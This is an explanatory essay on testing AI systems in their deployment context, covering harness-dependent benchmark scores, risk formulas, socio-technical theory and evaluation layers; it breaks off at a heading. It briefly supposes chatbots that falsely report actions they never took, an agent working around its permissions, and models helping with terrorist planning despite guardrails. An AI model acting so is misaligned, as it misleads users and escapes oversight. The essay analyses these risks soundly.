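# Testing AI systems in context: the socio-technical view of AI risk and the parameter space of inputs and deployment conditions

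## Background: models, systems, deployments and tests

Testing an AI system in context means checking how it behaves under the conditions in which people will use it. Those conditions include users' questions and the language they ask them in, the documents and tools the system can access, and what staff do with its answers. Many published AI scores come from narrower tests, in which a developer gives a model a fixed set of problems and reports the percentage it answers correctly. These scores help people compare models, but a hospital or city office deciding whether to use a product needs more information. The methods for getting that information come from safety engineering, software testing and statistics as well as AI research.

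In a hypothetical example, a city puts a chatbot on its website to advise residents on housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. Residents ask whether they qualify, which papers to send, and what happens if they take a second job. Some ask at midnight, after receiving an eviction notice. The chatbot can look up the city's policy documents, answers in ordinary language, and passes some cases to staff at the benefits office. The city buys the underlying model from a large AI company, and a contractor builds the rest of the system.

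### Model, system and deployment

The *model* is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs, considered alone. The city's model is a large language model, so its inputs and outputs are text. It has no information about the city's rules beyond what its training data contained.

The *AI system* is the model together with its prompts, tools, memory, filters and interface. For the chatbot, these include the standing instruction to stick to housing benefit, the document search, the record of the conversation so far, a filter that removes other people's personal details, the chat window, and the mechanism for handing a case to staff. A *deployment* is that system in use by particular people in a particular organisation and setting. Here it includes the residents, the benefits office with its opening hours and backlog, and the rules in force this year.

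Definitions of these terms vary. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) adapts the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system. Its example is a pipeline that prepares an image, runs a model on it and returns a probability for each class, so the system already includes more than a model. The paper uses "AI-enabled system" for the larger unit that can also contain human operators and ordinary electronics, which is closer to what "deployment" means here.

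These distinctions matter because the same weakness can cause different failures in a model and in the systems built on it. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, uses fabrication as its example. A general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot built on such a model might invent a refund policy, and a more autonomous chatbot might process the wrong refund or report an action it never took. The housing chatbot could similarly tell a resident "I have passed your case to an officer" when the handover had failed. Testing the model alone would not reveal this fault, because the handover is part of the system around it.

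### One model, two scores

A recent benchmark result shows why this distinction matters. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. A human or machine player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then win without wasting moves. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports both this score and a score of 70.3% for the same model. The two scores differ because of the harness, the software around a model that sets the tools it can reach, what it remembers between requests and how it manages its context (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*).

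A game runs over many turns. At each turn, the harness sends the model the state of the game and asks for the next action, and the model reasons before it answers. The standard harness then discards that reasoning, except for what the model has written in its notes, so the model must repeatedly rebuild much of its understanding from them. The adapted harness avoids this by keeping the reasoning available for the next turn, in a form outsiders cannot read, and condensing the record when it grows too long.

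ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published a fuller breakdown for the previous version of the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the adapted one, and the better result was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. The foundation also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before acting. On the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on this setting, and the model oddly did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). On the adapted harness, the score never fell below 96.7%, so someone who tested only there would have concluded that reasoning effort hardly matters.

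Even the ranking of models depends on the setup. On the standard harness, Faisal ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first at 81.2%, about eleven points above GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

OpenAI had raised the issue months earlier, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a rerun with the reasoning retained and the condensing switched on. The Decoder reported that OpenAI argued a benchmark never measures just the model, and that ARC Prize replied that a standard setup, without any one provider's special settings, keeps the comparison fair. Both arguments are right, and ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, since one shows how models compare through the same minimal interface and the other shows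 how well a model does with the features its provider built for it.

Each score is the result of a model and a harness together. The claim in The Next Web's headline, that the number came from the harness and *not* the model, goes too far, because no harness wins these games without a model, and the 62.7% also came from a model running in a harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model with "a 99.9% score", which is incomplete because the harness contributed too.

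Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, offers some further support from an open model run on a single graphics card. Each agent kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The best version scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, and Frieder credits this to many complementary choices, with no single component decisive. This is weaker evidence about harnesses than ARC Prize's comparison, which held the model fixed. Frieder compressed the model and, in some submissions, trained it further, so the model and harness changed together.

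The city's problem is that its contractor will build yet another harness, which ARC Prize has never run. Puzzle games are also very different from housing benefit work. ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows new models closely, judged in the review *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one writer's reading of mostly negative user feedback, so it should not carry much weight. But the weakness would matter to the city, because when a frightened tenant types half a sentence, the system's main task is to work out what the tenant wants.

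### Hazard, harm and risk

In safety engineering, *harm* is damage to people, property or the environment, and a *hazard* is a potential source of harm. If the chatbot's policy documents still include last year's income rules, that is a hazard, even if nobody is harmed for months. Harm occurs when a resident relies on the old rule and ends up in debt.

*Risk* brings in how likely the harm is and how bad. The standard definition comes from the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick, who in 1981 treated risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what follows if it does? Flehmig and colleagues collect the answers in a set, with one triplet for each scenario:

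$$R = \{(s_1, f_1, c_1),\ (s_2, f_2, c_2),\ \ldots,\ (s_n, f_n, c_n)\}$$

Here each $s$ is a scenario, $f$ is its likelihood and $c$ is its consequences, which can include several kinds of harm, each with its own probability. The set includes only the $n$ scenarios that someone has thought of and written down.

The following two triplets for the chatbot use invented numbers. In the first, a resident asks whether she must report a new part-time job, the search returns the old rule, and the chatbot tells her no. The city expects this about twenty times a year, and each time the office overpays and later claims back £900. In the second, a resident has an eviction hearing in the morning, the handover to staff fails, and he goes to the hearing without help and loses his home. The city expects this once in five years.

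Some authors reduce the set of triplets to one number. Flehmig and colleagues quote a version from Dan Hendrycks's 2024 textbook on AI safety, which multiplies the probability of each hazardous event by its severity, by people's exposure to it and by their vulnerability, and then adds up the results. A single number makes it easy to compare two designs, but it leaves out differences that a city ought to see. The total is the same whether forty residents lose £50 each or one resident loses £2,000, whereas the triplets record the two cases differently.

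Testing the model can show the city how often it misreads a rule it has been given, but that is only part of what the city needs to fill in a triplet. The likelihood of the part-time-job scenario also depends on how many residents take such jobs and how promptly the office replaces old documents. The consequence depends on whether a caseworker catches the mistake before the money goes out, and on whether the resident has savings. This is the starting point of the socio-technical view, which holds that the risk of an AI system depends on the people, organisations and settings around the model as well as on the model. Model testing is still useful because a model that garbles Somali will probably do so in every city that buys it, and testing for this once costs less than testing for it in each city.

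### Tests, evaluations and benchmarks

A *test* runs a model or system under stated conditions and compares the result with a criterion. The city might ask the chatbot about a second job and check that the answer matches the current rule. An *evaluation* is the larger process of choosing tests, scoring them, setting thresholds and judging whether the model or system is good enough for some purpose. People in AI use "eval" for both, which causes confusion.

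A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so different people can run it on different models and compare the results. Because the tasks stay the same, they can leak into training data. A high score may then reflect memory more than skill, a problem researchers call data contamination. Developers can also tune a model to a familiar test until it does well only on that test. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that, for these reasons, the ARC Prize Foundation reports state-of-the-art scores only on tasks it keeps wholly or partly private.

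Keeping benchmark questions private protects comparisons between results, but it does not make the tasks resemble real work. Singapore AISI therefore treats benchmarks as a possible starting point and asks for test material that reflects the real use. For a medical documentation system, that means summaries of conversations between clinicians and patients instead of multiple-choice questions. It also asks evaluators to access the system as users do, with the same tools and filters in place. Results from such tests are hard to compare because, for example, each city's chatbot has its own documents and residents. The institute lists this among the unsolved problems.

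Thresholds are also harder to set for systems, because no universal pass mark exists. Singapore AISI suggests comparing a system with its previous version or with how well people do the same work, and naming some failures as unacceptable whatever the average result. The city might name a wrong appeal deadline as one such failure. If a test finds one, the contractor has to fix the fault and test again.

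Even if the next round turns up no wrong deadlines, the city cannot conclude that the chatbot never gives one. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing ordinary programs can reveal bugs but can never prove their absence. "It never fails" is a claim about every permitted case, so one failure refutes it, but no number of passes can prove it while some cases remain untried. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, there are about $10^{74}$ possible twenty-word messages. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

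Engineers often reason from one case to similar ones. If a sound bridge carries forty tonnes, it will carry thirty. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for language models, where rewording a question can change the answer. Even the same question can get a different answer on a second try, because these models usually select words partly at random. Tests can also easily miss rare failures. A chatbot that answers one question in a thousand wrongly has about a 61% chance of answering 500 randomly drawn questions without an error.

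There are exceptions. Testers can try every input to a benefit calculator that accepts only 48 combinations of household and rent band and always gives the same output for the same input. Programmers can also prove things about simple pieces of code. For example, they could prove that the chatbot hands over every message containing the word "eviction", but not that every resident who faces eviction will use the word.

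Tests can therefore support a more modest claim, that the system passed a given number of cases, chosen in a given way, under given conditions. Before the city can make such a claim about the chatbot, it has to decide whether to test the model alone, the whole system, or the system together with the residents who ask questions and the staff who pick up their cases. It also has to choose which conditions to test under, since it cannot try them all.

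## What it means to call an AI system socio-technical

The case for including residents and staff in a test of the chatbot rests on an idea from around 1950. Researchers in British coal mines developed it after seeing that mines with similar machinery did well or badly depending on how the miners organised their work. Safety engineers later used it to explain accidents in which every part had worked as intended.

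### From coal mines to safety engineering

In 1949 Britain's newly nationalised coal mines had more machinery than before, but output had not risen to match. Miners were leaving for factory jobs, absence averaged 20%, and disputes were frequent. Eric Trist, a researcher at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner training there, looked for part of the explanation in the longwall method of mining. In *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*, Trist and Bamforth (1951) described how the method had disrupted the small teams that used to run themselves underground.

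Trist (1981) later described the background in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*. Before mechanisation, a small group of miners was responsible for the whole cycle of getting coal. On a longwall, one shift got the coal and two others prepared the face and moved the equipment. Each man had a single task, and supervisors coordinated the work, which the groups had once done themselves. Bamforth had also found a counterexample at his old colliery, where miners on a new seam had gone back to self-organising groups while using modern equipment. Absence and accident rates there were low, and output was high. The regional coal board stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in the 1951 paper. Its managers said such groups could never work on a longwall.

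They were wrong about that. In a later study in Durham, the Tavistock researchers compared two longwall faces that, by Trist's account, had the same conditions, equipment and kind of workforce. On one of them, groups of 40 to 50 men swapped jobs, arranged their own shifts and worked out how to share the pay. Output on that face was 25% higher and costs were lower, with half the accidents, sickness and absence. This is one comparison, reported by researchers who favoured the idea, so the exact figures should be read with some caution. It is still informative because the two faces used the same machinery but organised the work differently. ARC Prize made a similar comparison when it held the model fixed and changed the software around it.

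Trist concluded that engineers should stop designing the machinery first and then fitting people around it. The alternative is *joint optimisation*, which means choosing the technology and the organisation of work together, for the best combined result. IEEE's *Sociotechnical systems* describes this as the core design principle of the theory. Suppose the city can buy a chatbot that answers every question or one that hands doubtful cases to staff, and that it can run the benefits office with or without a duty officer to take those cases. The table gives invented figures for how many residents out of 100 get the right advice.

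| | No duty officer | Duty officer |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers everything | 80 | 82 |
| Chatbot hands over doubtful cases | 70 | 93 |

A contractor who tests both chatbots in the office as it stands will choose the one that answers everything, by 80 to 70. A manager who then considers adding a duty officer will find that it helps only two more residents, and will probably decide against the expense. Each choice is sensible on its own, but together they leave 13 residents in every 100 with worse advice than the city could have given them.

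Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, helped bring this way of thinking to the study of accidents. In a 1997 paper, *Risk management in a dynamic society*, he described safety as the work of a hierarchy, from governments and regulators through company managers to the staff who do the job. Pressure to save money and effort at every level gradually moves everyday practice towards the edge of what is safe. One of his examples was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. Decisions about ship design, harbour design, loading and scheduling all contributed, and the people who made them could not easily see how their decisions would combine.

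Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, makes the general claim in her book *Engineering a Safer World* that safety is an *emergent* property, meaning that it arises from how a system's parts interact. In one of her examples, an engineer can test whether a valve is reliable by opening and closing it many times, but cannot tell whether it is safe without knowing what plant it is in and what happens there when it opens. She also cites the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the jolt of the landing legs unfolding produced a signal that the software interpreted as touchdown, so it shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software each behaved as their designers had specified.

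The same thing could happen at the benefits office. The chatbot correctly sends an urgent case to the office's mailbox on a Tuesday. Staff clear the mailbox every Monday, as their procedure requires, so nobody from the office helps the resident prepare for his eviction hearing that Friday. Neither a test of the chatbot nor an audit of the staff would find a fault. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, class a model's benchmark results for fairness, safety or alignment as properties of a component, which are necessary for responsible design but do not establish that the whole system is safe.

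### What the term adds

A *socio-technical system* consists of people, organisation and technology, and its behaviour cannot be worked out by examining any one part. Strictly speaking, a chatbot is only the technical part of such a system, so "socio-technical" describes the deployment better than it describes the software.

If the term meant only that technology has users, it would be a truism. The actual claim is stronger, and a little notation makes the difference clear. Let $r(m, c)$ be the risk of using system $m$ in context $c$. The truism is that $r$ changes with $c$. The socio-technical claim is that the *difference* between two systems,

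$$r(m_1, c) - r(m_2, c),$$

also changes with $c$, and sometimes changes sign. If it never changed sign, the city could rank chatbots in a laboratory and trust the ranking in every office. In the invented table it does: the chatbot that answers everything is ahead by 10 residents without a duty officer and behind by 11 with one. The claim can also turn out false in a particular case. A chatbot that garbles Somali may well be the worse choice in every office with Somali-speaking residents.

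Improving one part of a system can make the whole worse. Flehmig and colleagues give the example of a highly reliable AI system whose operators stop paying attention because they rarely see it fail. This is part of what they mean by emergence, one of the five marks they list of a socio-technical system. The others are interdependence, complexity, adaptability and non-linearity, where a small disturbance has a disproportionately large effect.

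Research on user interfaces overlaps with the socio-technical view. An interface researcher might study whether residents notice the button for reaching an officer. That matters, but a better button would not have helped the man whose message sat in the mailbox until Monday. The socio-technical view also covers what residents don't see, such as the backlog and whether managers give staff time to deal with referrals.

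A single chatbot in an office of six people is part of a socio-technical system even if it has no society-wide effects, such as job losses or falling trust in the news. Trist distinguished three levels of study: the immediate work group, the whole organisation, and "macrosocial" systems such as industries and communities. The city's test mostly covers the first two. Trist also reports that his colleague Fred Emery wanted to reserve the term "socio-technical" for organisations that depend directly on material means for what they produce. That definition includes a coal mine but excludes a chess club whose secretary sends e-mails.

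### Five ways to leave out too much

Every test leaves something out. Computer scientists learn to leave things out deliberately, a practice called *abstraction*. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, a 2019 paper by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues, describes five "traps", or ways abstraction goes wrong. The paper is about attempts to make machine learning fair, but the traps apply to safety as well.

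The *framing trap* is the mistake of studying too small a part of the system. The city would make this mistake if it scored the chatbot's answers but ignored what caseworkers do with the cases the chatbot passes on.

The *portability trap* is to assume that a system that works in one setting will work in another. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Boeing, which argued to regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX 8. The subsystem worked differently there, in ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Selling the chatbot to a neighbouring city because it worked in the first would be the same mistake if the neighbour had different rules and no staff to take referrals.

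People fall into the *formalism trap* when they replace a contested social idea with a formula. The developers of an American healthcare model, another of Kroll and colleagues' examples, measured how ill patients were by the past cost of their care. Black patients spend less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. If the city defined fairness as an equal rate of correct answers for every language group, a resident who got a wrong answer and had no way to challenge it would still have a reasonable complaint.

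The *ripple effect trap* is forgetting that a new technology changes the setting it enters. Once residents learn that the word "eviction" brings a human reply, more of them will use it, and caseworkers may stop treating it as urgent. Finally, the *solutionism trap* is assuming that the answer has to be technical, when a shorter claim form, for example, might help more residents than any chatbot.

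These names are useful for reviewing a test plan, but they do not determine how much of a system's surroundings a test should include. This is a general problem for the socio-technical view.

### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, offers a more practical scheme. It builds on Leveson's work and sorts evaluations into three layers, each covering more context than the last.

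*Capability* evaluation covers the AI system and its technical components, including training data and filters. Here the city would measure how often the chatbot gives a wrong appeal deadline. *Human interaction* evaluation covers the people who use the system. The city would find out whether residents understand the answer, believe it and act on it. *Systemic impact* evaluation covers the larger structures around the system, from a single clinic to the labour market. The city might check whether more residents are losing appeals, or whether people without internet access now wait longer for an appointment.

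Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and the boundaries between them are gradual. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) proposes a rough division of labour. The model's developer would take most of the responsibility for capability, the application's developer for human interaction, and outside parties such as public bodies for systemic impact. For the chatbot, these parties would be the AI company, the contractor and the city or national government.

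Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety evaluations they could find for generative AI and assigned each to a layer. Of these, 85.6% were capability evaluations, 9.1% dealt with human interaction and 5.3% with systemic impact. The figures date from October 2023 and cover only work that the authors and their reviewers already knew about.

For *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), Rauh, Marchal and colleagues systematically searched academic databases, policy organisations' websites and developers' documents. They reviewed more than 200 evaluations and again found that most assessed model outputs in isolation. Evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact were more common for some risks, notably socioeconomic and environmental harms. Capability testing was also narrow. Of 95 evaluations of toxic output and the misrepresentation of social groups, 23% measured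 bias through associations between binary gender and occupation, while traits such as age, disability and religion received much less attention. The search covered only English-language work and ended on 15 December 2023, so it updates the earlier findings by only two months. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) later made a similar complaint, arguing that evaluation metrics must apply to real-world performance.

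The percentages are easy to overinterpret because they count published methods, not how often each is used. Capability tests are also easy to write and share, whereas a study in a working hospital is slow and expensive, so capability tests would probably be in the majority even in a field with sensible priorities. The 85.6% may also include tests of more than bare models, because the capability layer covers filters and other parts of the system. The count does support the narrower conclusion that a developer looking in 2023 for ready-made ways to test human interaction would have found few.

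### Is safety a property of the model?

Some critics go beyond calling for more kinds of evaluation. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can even ask a meaningful safety question about a model without specifying a context. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and their central example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an e-mail that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

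1. Whether an output does harm often depends on facts outside it. A phishing e-mail may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link.
2. The model often cannot see those facts, and a person who wants to misuse it can keep them hidden.
3. A model that sees the same request from a fraudster and a marketing department has to treat them alike, so it can help both or refuse both.
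4. Refusing both is too costly when most of the people asking are honest.
5. Therefore the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, for example in e-mail scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

The third premise is close to a matter of logic, since a model cannot act on a difference that it has no way to detect. The fourth depends on numbers, and a simple calculation makes this visible. Let $p$ be the probability that the person asking intends harm, given everything the model can see. Let $H$ be the extra harm that the answer would make possible in that case, and $B$ the benefit of the answer to an honest person. On average, refusing is better when

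$$pH > (1-p)B.$$

Suppose that one request in 1,000 for a business e-mail comes from a fraudster, and that the resulting fraud does 200 times as much harm as an honest e-mail does good. If $B$ is the benefit of an honest e-mail, the expected harm is $0.2B$ and the expected benefit is $0.999B$, so the model should write the e-mail. With these invented figures, Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion follows.

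Different values give different results, which explains the exceptions the essay allows. For sexual images of children, $B$ is zero, so the model should always refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed sexual images of adults made without the subject's consent as another exception, then corrected themselves after a reader pointed out that the model cannot know whether the subject has consented. They still consider a ban on all nude images worthwhile, because it inconveniences honest users relatively little.

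$H$ includes only the *extra* harm that the answer causes. If the fraudster could easily have written the e-mail without help, the answer adds little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the marginal risk and recommend basing decisions about releasing models on it. They also point out that a company that hosts a model can review hundreds of requests from one account, which is much more informative than a single request. The company can therefore estimate $p$ better than the model could when it answered.

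Few residents are trying to misuse the city's housing-benefit chatbot, so the city's main problem is different. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias, and that studying models makes sense for harms such as overreliance on flawed legal advice. Housing advice is very close to that example, so their essay is not a reason to skip testing the city's model on housing law. Leveson gives a better argument for testing the whole deployment, which is that accidents can arise from interactions between parts that work correctly.

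O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or the deployment, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse and testing them with hostile prompts are not useless. Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "property". Whether arsenic harms someone depends on the dose and whether they swallow it, but it still makes sense to label the bottle as poison because the danger is much the same in any kitchen. Similarly, it is fair to call a danger a property of the model when it changes little across the contexts in which people are likely to use the model.

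### Three hard cases

A model that gives dangerous help in almost any setting seems dangerous in itself, like arsenic. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, published pilot results from a Tech Against Terrorism benchmark in which almost one-third of the models' responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity, despite guardrails meant to prevent it. The article treats willingness to help as a property of the model, to be measured separately from its capability, which is reasonable if the model gives the same help in every product that uses it. When the possible harm is enormous, refusal can be right even if almost everyone asking is honest. For example, if one request in 100,000 is malicious and the harm it would cause is ten million times the benefit of an ordinary request, the expected harm is about a hundred times the expected benefit.

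Narayanan and Kapoor would question the size of the harm. They argue that information about pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts of making a biological weapon are getting materials, growing the organism and spreading it. They were judging the models of March 2024, and their argument weakens as models get better at helping with those practical steps. They also call for testing that would give early warning of such advances. Still, the benchmark's one-third figure is a share of responses and doesn't measure how many attacks would follow. It identifies a hazard, but estimating the risk requires knowing who asks, what else they have access to and whether they could carry out the plan.

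It is harder to say whether open-weight models support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety is not a property of the model. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers set by training, lets anyone run the model on their own computers, remove its filters and train away its refusals. This seems to support their view, because strangers can delete the model's safeguards. But the developer also has no control over later deployments, so it can reduce risk only by changing the model itself. Some of those changes may last, since a model that never learned something is harder to misuse than one that learned it and was then trained to refuse. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which is generally critical of the focus on models, acknowledges evidence that changing the training data may be highly effective against certain harms from open-weight models.

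Testing before release matters more for an open model, although it reveals less about any particular deployment. The tests should include versions with the refusals removed, since some users will run those. The conclusion may still differ by type of misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the marginal risk of open models was low for automatically finding software vulnerabilities and substantial for intimate images made without consent. Because controlling which models exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) recommend that society also prepare for the models that will spread anyway, which moves part of the safety work outside the model.

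The third case is an agent with no human user. Suppose that the city runs one overnight to compare benefit claims with payroll records and suspend payments that look wrong. People are still part of this system. An official chose the threshold for suspending a payment and gave the agent permission to do it, an employer typed the payroll records, and a family finds out in the morning that the rent money has not arrived. The harm from a mistaken suspension depends on whether the office can reverse it before the rent is due. A tester should therefore ask who can start, stop, correct or suffer from what the agent does, instead of asking who the user is.

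But this case also weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's premises, that a model has little information about its context. That is true of a chatbot that receives a single request, but an agent may be able to search the records, read the policy and write to the official in charge, so its mistakes can't all be blamed on missing context. If one model works around its permissions in many offices, that tendency is for practical purposes a property of the model, and its developer is the right party to fix it. The damage will still depend on which permissions each office gave it.

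### Objections

The complaint that the socio-technical view is too vague to guide a test has some merit. Kroll and colleagues define an "AI system" to include data pipelines and user interfaces as well as procurement, individual incentives, cultural beliefs and political-economic forces. They define it this broadly because they study how organisations drift into disaster, but testers cannot vary political-economic forces. If everything is part of the system, it is hard to tell who is responsible for a failed test or what a passed test shows.

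The Knight essay suggests narrowing the conditions to test by starting with a harm and working backwards to the conditions that produce it. For the resident who loses his home, these include the chatbot's handover, the mailbox, the duty officer's hours and the hearing date. The tester can include every condition that would noticeably change the likelihood or severity of the harm, and leave out the rest until there is evidence that they matter. The tester also has to turn each condition into something observable. For example, "office culture" is too vague to test, but the tester can replace it with "hours until someone opens a referral", with values of 1, 24 and 72. The socio-technical view gives testers a reason to look for these values but doesn't supply them, so the complaint about vagueness is fair against anyone who adopts the view without going on to find them.

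Another objection is that the model is the most efficient place to act, because one repair reaches every product built on it. The Knight essay answers with an analogy to Hurricane Katrina. After the storm, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood-control system, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. This shows that repairing the levee was not enough, but the analogy is only half convincing, because a city that repaired everything else would also have been in serious trouble. The sensible approach is to compare what each repair would prevent, and for a fault that appears in every deployment, repairing the model will often prevent the most harm.

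Another worry is that if safety depends on context, an AI company can blame the contractor, who can blame the office. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their view makes responsibility "extremely messy", and suggest that part of the appeal of model-level safety is that it would make accountability clear. But a narrow focus on models does not stop people from shifting blame either. Kroll and colleagues complain that many technical approaches to AI safety already push responsibility onto front-line developers and consumers. When several parties contribute to a harm, each can still be held to specific duties, as Weidinger and Isaac's division of labour shows.

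### Putting a number on it

Flehmig and colleagues, in their December 2025 paper, try to make the idea precise by adding it to the formula for risk. They multiply the usual set of scenarios, likelihoods and consequences by a new variable called *socio-technical alignment*, or STA:

$$R = STA \times \{(s_1, f_1, c_1),\ \ldots,\ (s_n, f_n, c_n)\}$$

"Alignment" here means how well the AI system, its operators and the organisation fit together. STA can take any value above 0 and up to 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, a lower value means that a good fit reduces it, and a higher value means that a poor fit increases it. The variable depends on three others:

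$$STA = f(STA_{tech},\ STA_{human},\ STA_{org})$$

The technical part includes how clearly the AI system or its developers communicate the system's task and limits. The human part covers the operators' competence, knowledge and trust in the system, and the organisational part covers training and safety culture. STA falls below 1 only if all three are good.

The paper's example is bunkering (loading fuel onto a ship) with liquid hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks and its concentration in the air passes the level at which it can burn, an automatic system shuts everything down. An AI system predicts whether the concentration will pass that level in 200 seconds, so that operators in the control room can act before a shutdown is needed. The paper compares a simple design with one that adds two safeguards, a monitor for the AI system and a check on its input data.

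A conventional analysis would probably favour the extra safeguards, since they reduce the number of leaks that the AI fails to predict. Flehmig and colleagues point out that they also give the operators more to understand. If nobody explains the monitor well, or if it contradicts the AI and the operators have no procedure for deciding which to believe, they may ignore a correct warning, which could make the safer-looking design more dangerous. The example shows why engineers should not assess a safeguard separately from the people who use it, but the comparison is entirely qualitative. Flehmig and colleagues calculate no value of STA for either design and say that their example is not a formal validation.

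Suppose, with invented figures, that the safeguards cut the likelihood of an accident by 40% and raise STA from 1 to 1.5. The risk is then $0.6 \times 1.5 = 0.9$ times what it was, so the new design is better. If STA rises to 1.8 instead, the risk is 1.08 times what it was, and the new design is worse. Choosing between the designs therefore requires telling an STA of 1.5 from one of 1.8, and no scale can yet do this. The paper lists three obstacles: the data may not exist, the assessment needs expert judgement, and it is unclear how to weight the three parts.

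The form of the expression also causes problems. The paper explains the multiplication sign only as "interaction" and gives no rule for multiplying a set of scenarios by a number. If STA multiplies every likelihood, then better training on income rules would reduce the risk of a missed eviction hearing by the same proportion as the risk of an overpayment, which makes little sense. The upper limit of 2 also implies that even a terrible organisation can only double the risk. The expression may also count the same effect twice, because the city's estimate that twenty residents a year will receive an overpayment presumably already allows for the caseworkers who catch some of the mistakes. The paper accepts that the traditional formula can already contain such effects, but raises the concern that analysts overlook them when no variable is named for them.

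As a reminder to ask about training, explanations and safety culture, STA is useful. As a measurement, it does not exist yet. A less elegant alternative is to leave the original formula alone and let its entries depend on the conditions of use:

$$R(x) = \{(s_1, f_1(x), c_1(x)),\ \ldots,\ (s_n, f_n(x), c_n(x))\}$$

Here $x$ is a list of conditions, such as the resident's language, the age of the policy documents and whether a duty officer is at work. These conditions can affect each scenario differently. For example, a duty officer makes a missed hearing less likely but may not change the risk from an outdated income rule. The city must estimate many more quantities than a single STA, but it can observe how long referrals wait, and it can run the chatbot with and without the duty officer present and count the outcomes.

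## How results change when people use the system

The city can count such outcomes only by running the chatbot with residents and staff, which takes longer than testing it alone. The extra work is worthwhile if the two kinds of test give different results. Some of the clearest evidence that they do comes from medicine, where researchers have given the same cases to language models alone and to people using those models.

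### The gap and the benefit

Let $A$ be the share of cases that a system gets right when a tester gives it the complete case and asks directly. Let $U$ be the share that people get right when they use the system, and $W$ the share they get right without it. Then $A - U$ is the gap between the system's own accuracy and the accuracy people reach with it, and $U - W$ is the benefit of having the system.

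Suppose, with invented figures, that the housing chatbot gives the right advice on 90 of 100 written cases. Residents take the right step in 60 of those cases when they use the chatbot, and in 50 when they use the city's leaflets. They do 30 points worse than the chatbot does alone, but still better than they would with the leaflets. If residents with the leaflets had taken the right step in 65 cases, the city would be paying for a chatbot that left residents worse off. People can also do better than the system does alone, if they catch its mistakes.

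A shift in input data, where a system receives different cases from those in its test, can look like the same problem. For instance, the city might test the chatbot in spring, but many more students apply in autumn. Testers can detect a shift without recruiting anyone, by collecting the new messages and scoring the answers. But the gap can appear even when the cases stay the same, because it comes from what people leave out of their messages and what they do with the replies.

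The two problems overlap. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) introduces the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a case that someone has already organised for the model and what a patient types. Recorded first messages would show some of this difference. They are much less useful for the rest of the conversation, because a patient's second message depends on the model's first reply.

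A badly designed benchmark is a different problem, because its score is misleading even about the model alone. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care). The models were right 63.6% of the time when the prompts imposed an exam-style format, and 70.1% of the time on matched messages written as a patient might write them. No patients took part, so this difference cannot come from how people used the answers. The models also did better in the more lifelike format, whereas the usual worry is that they will do worse.

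### The Oxford study

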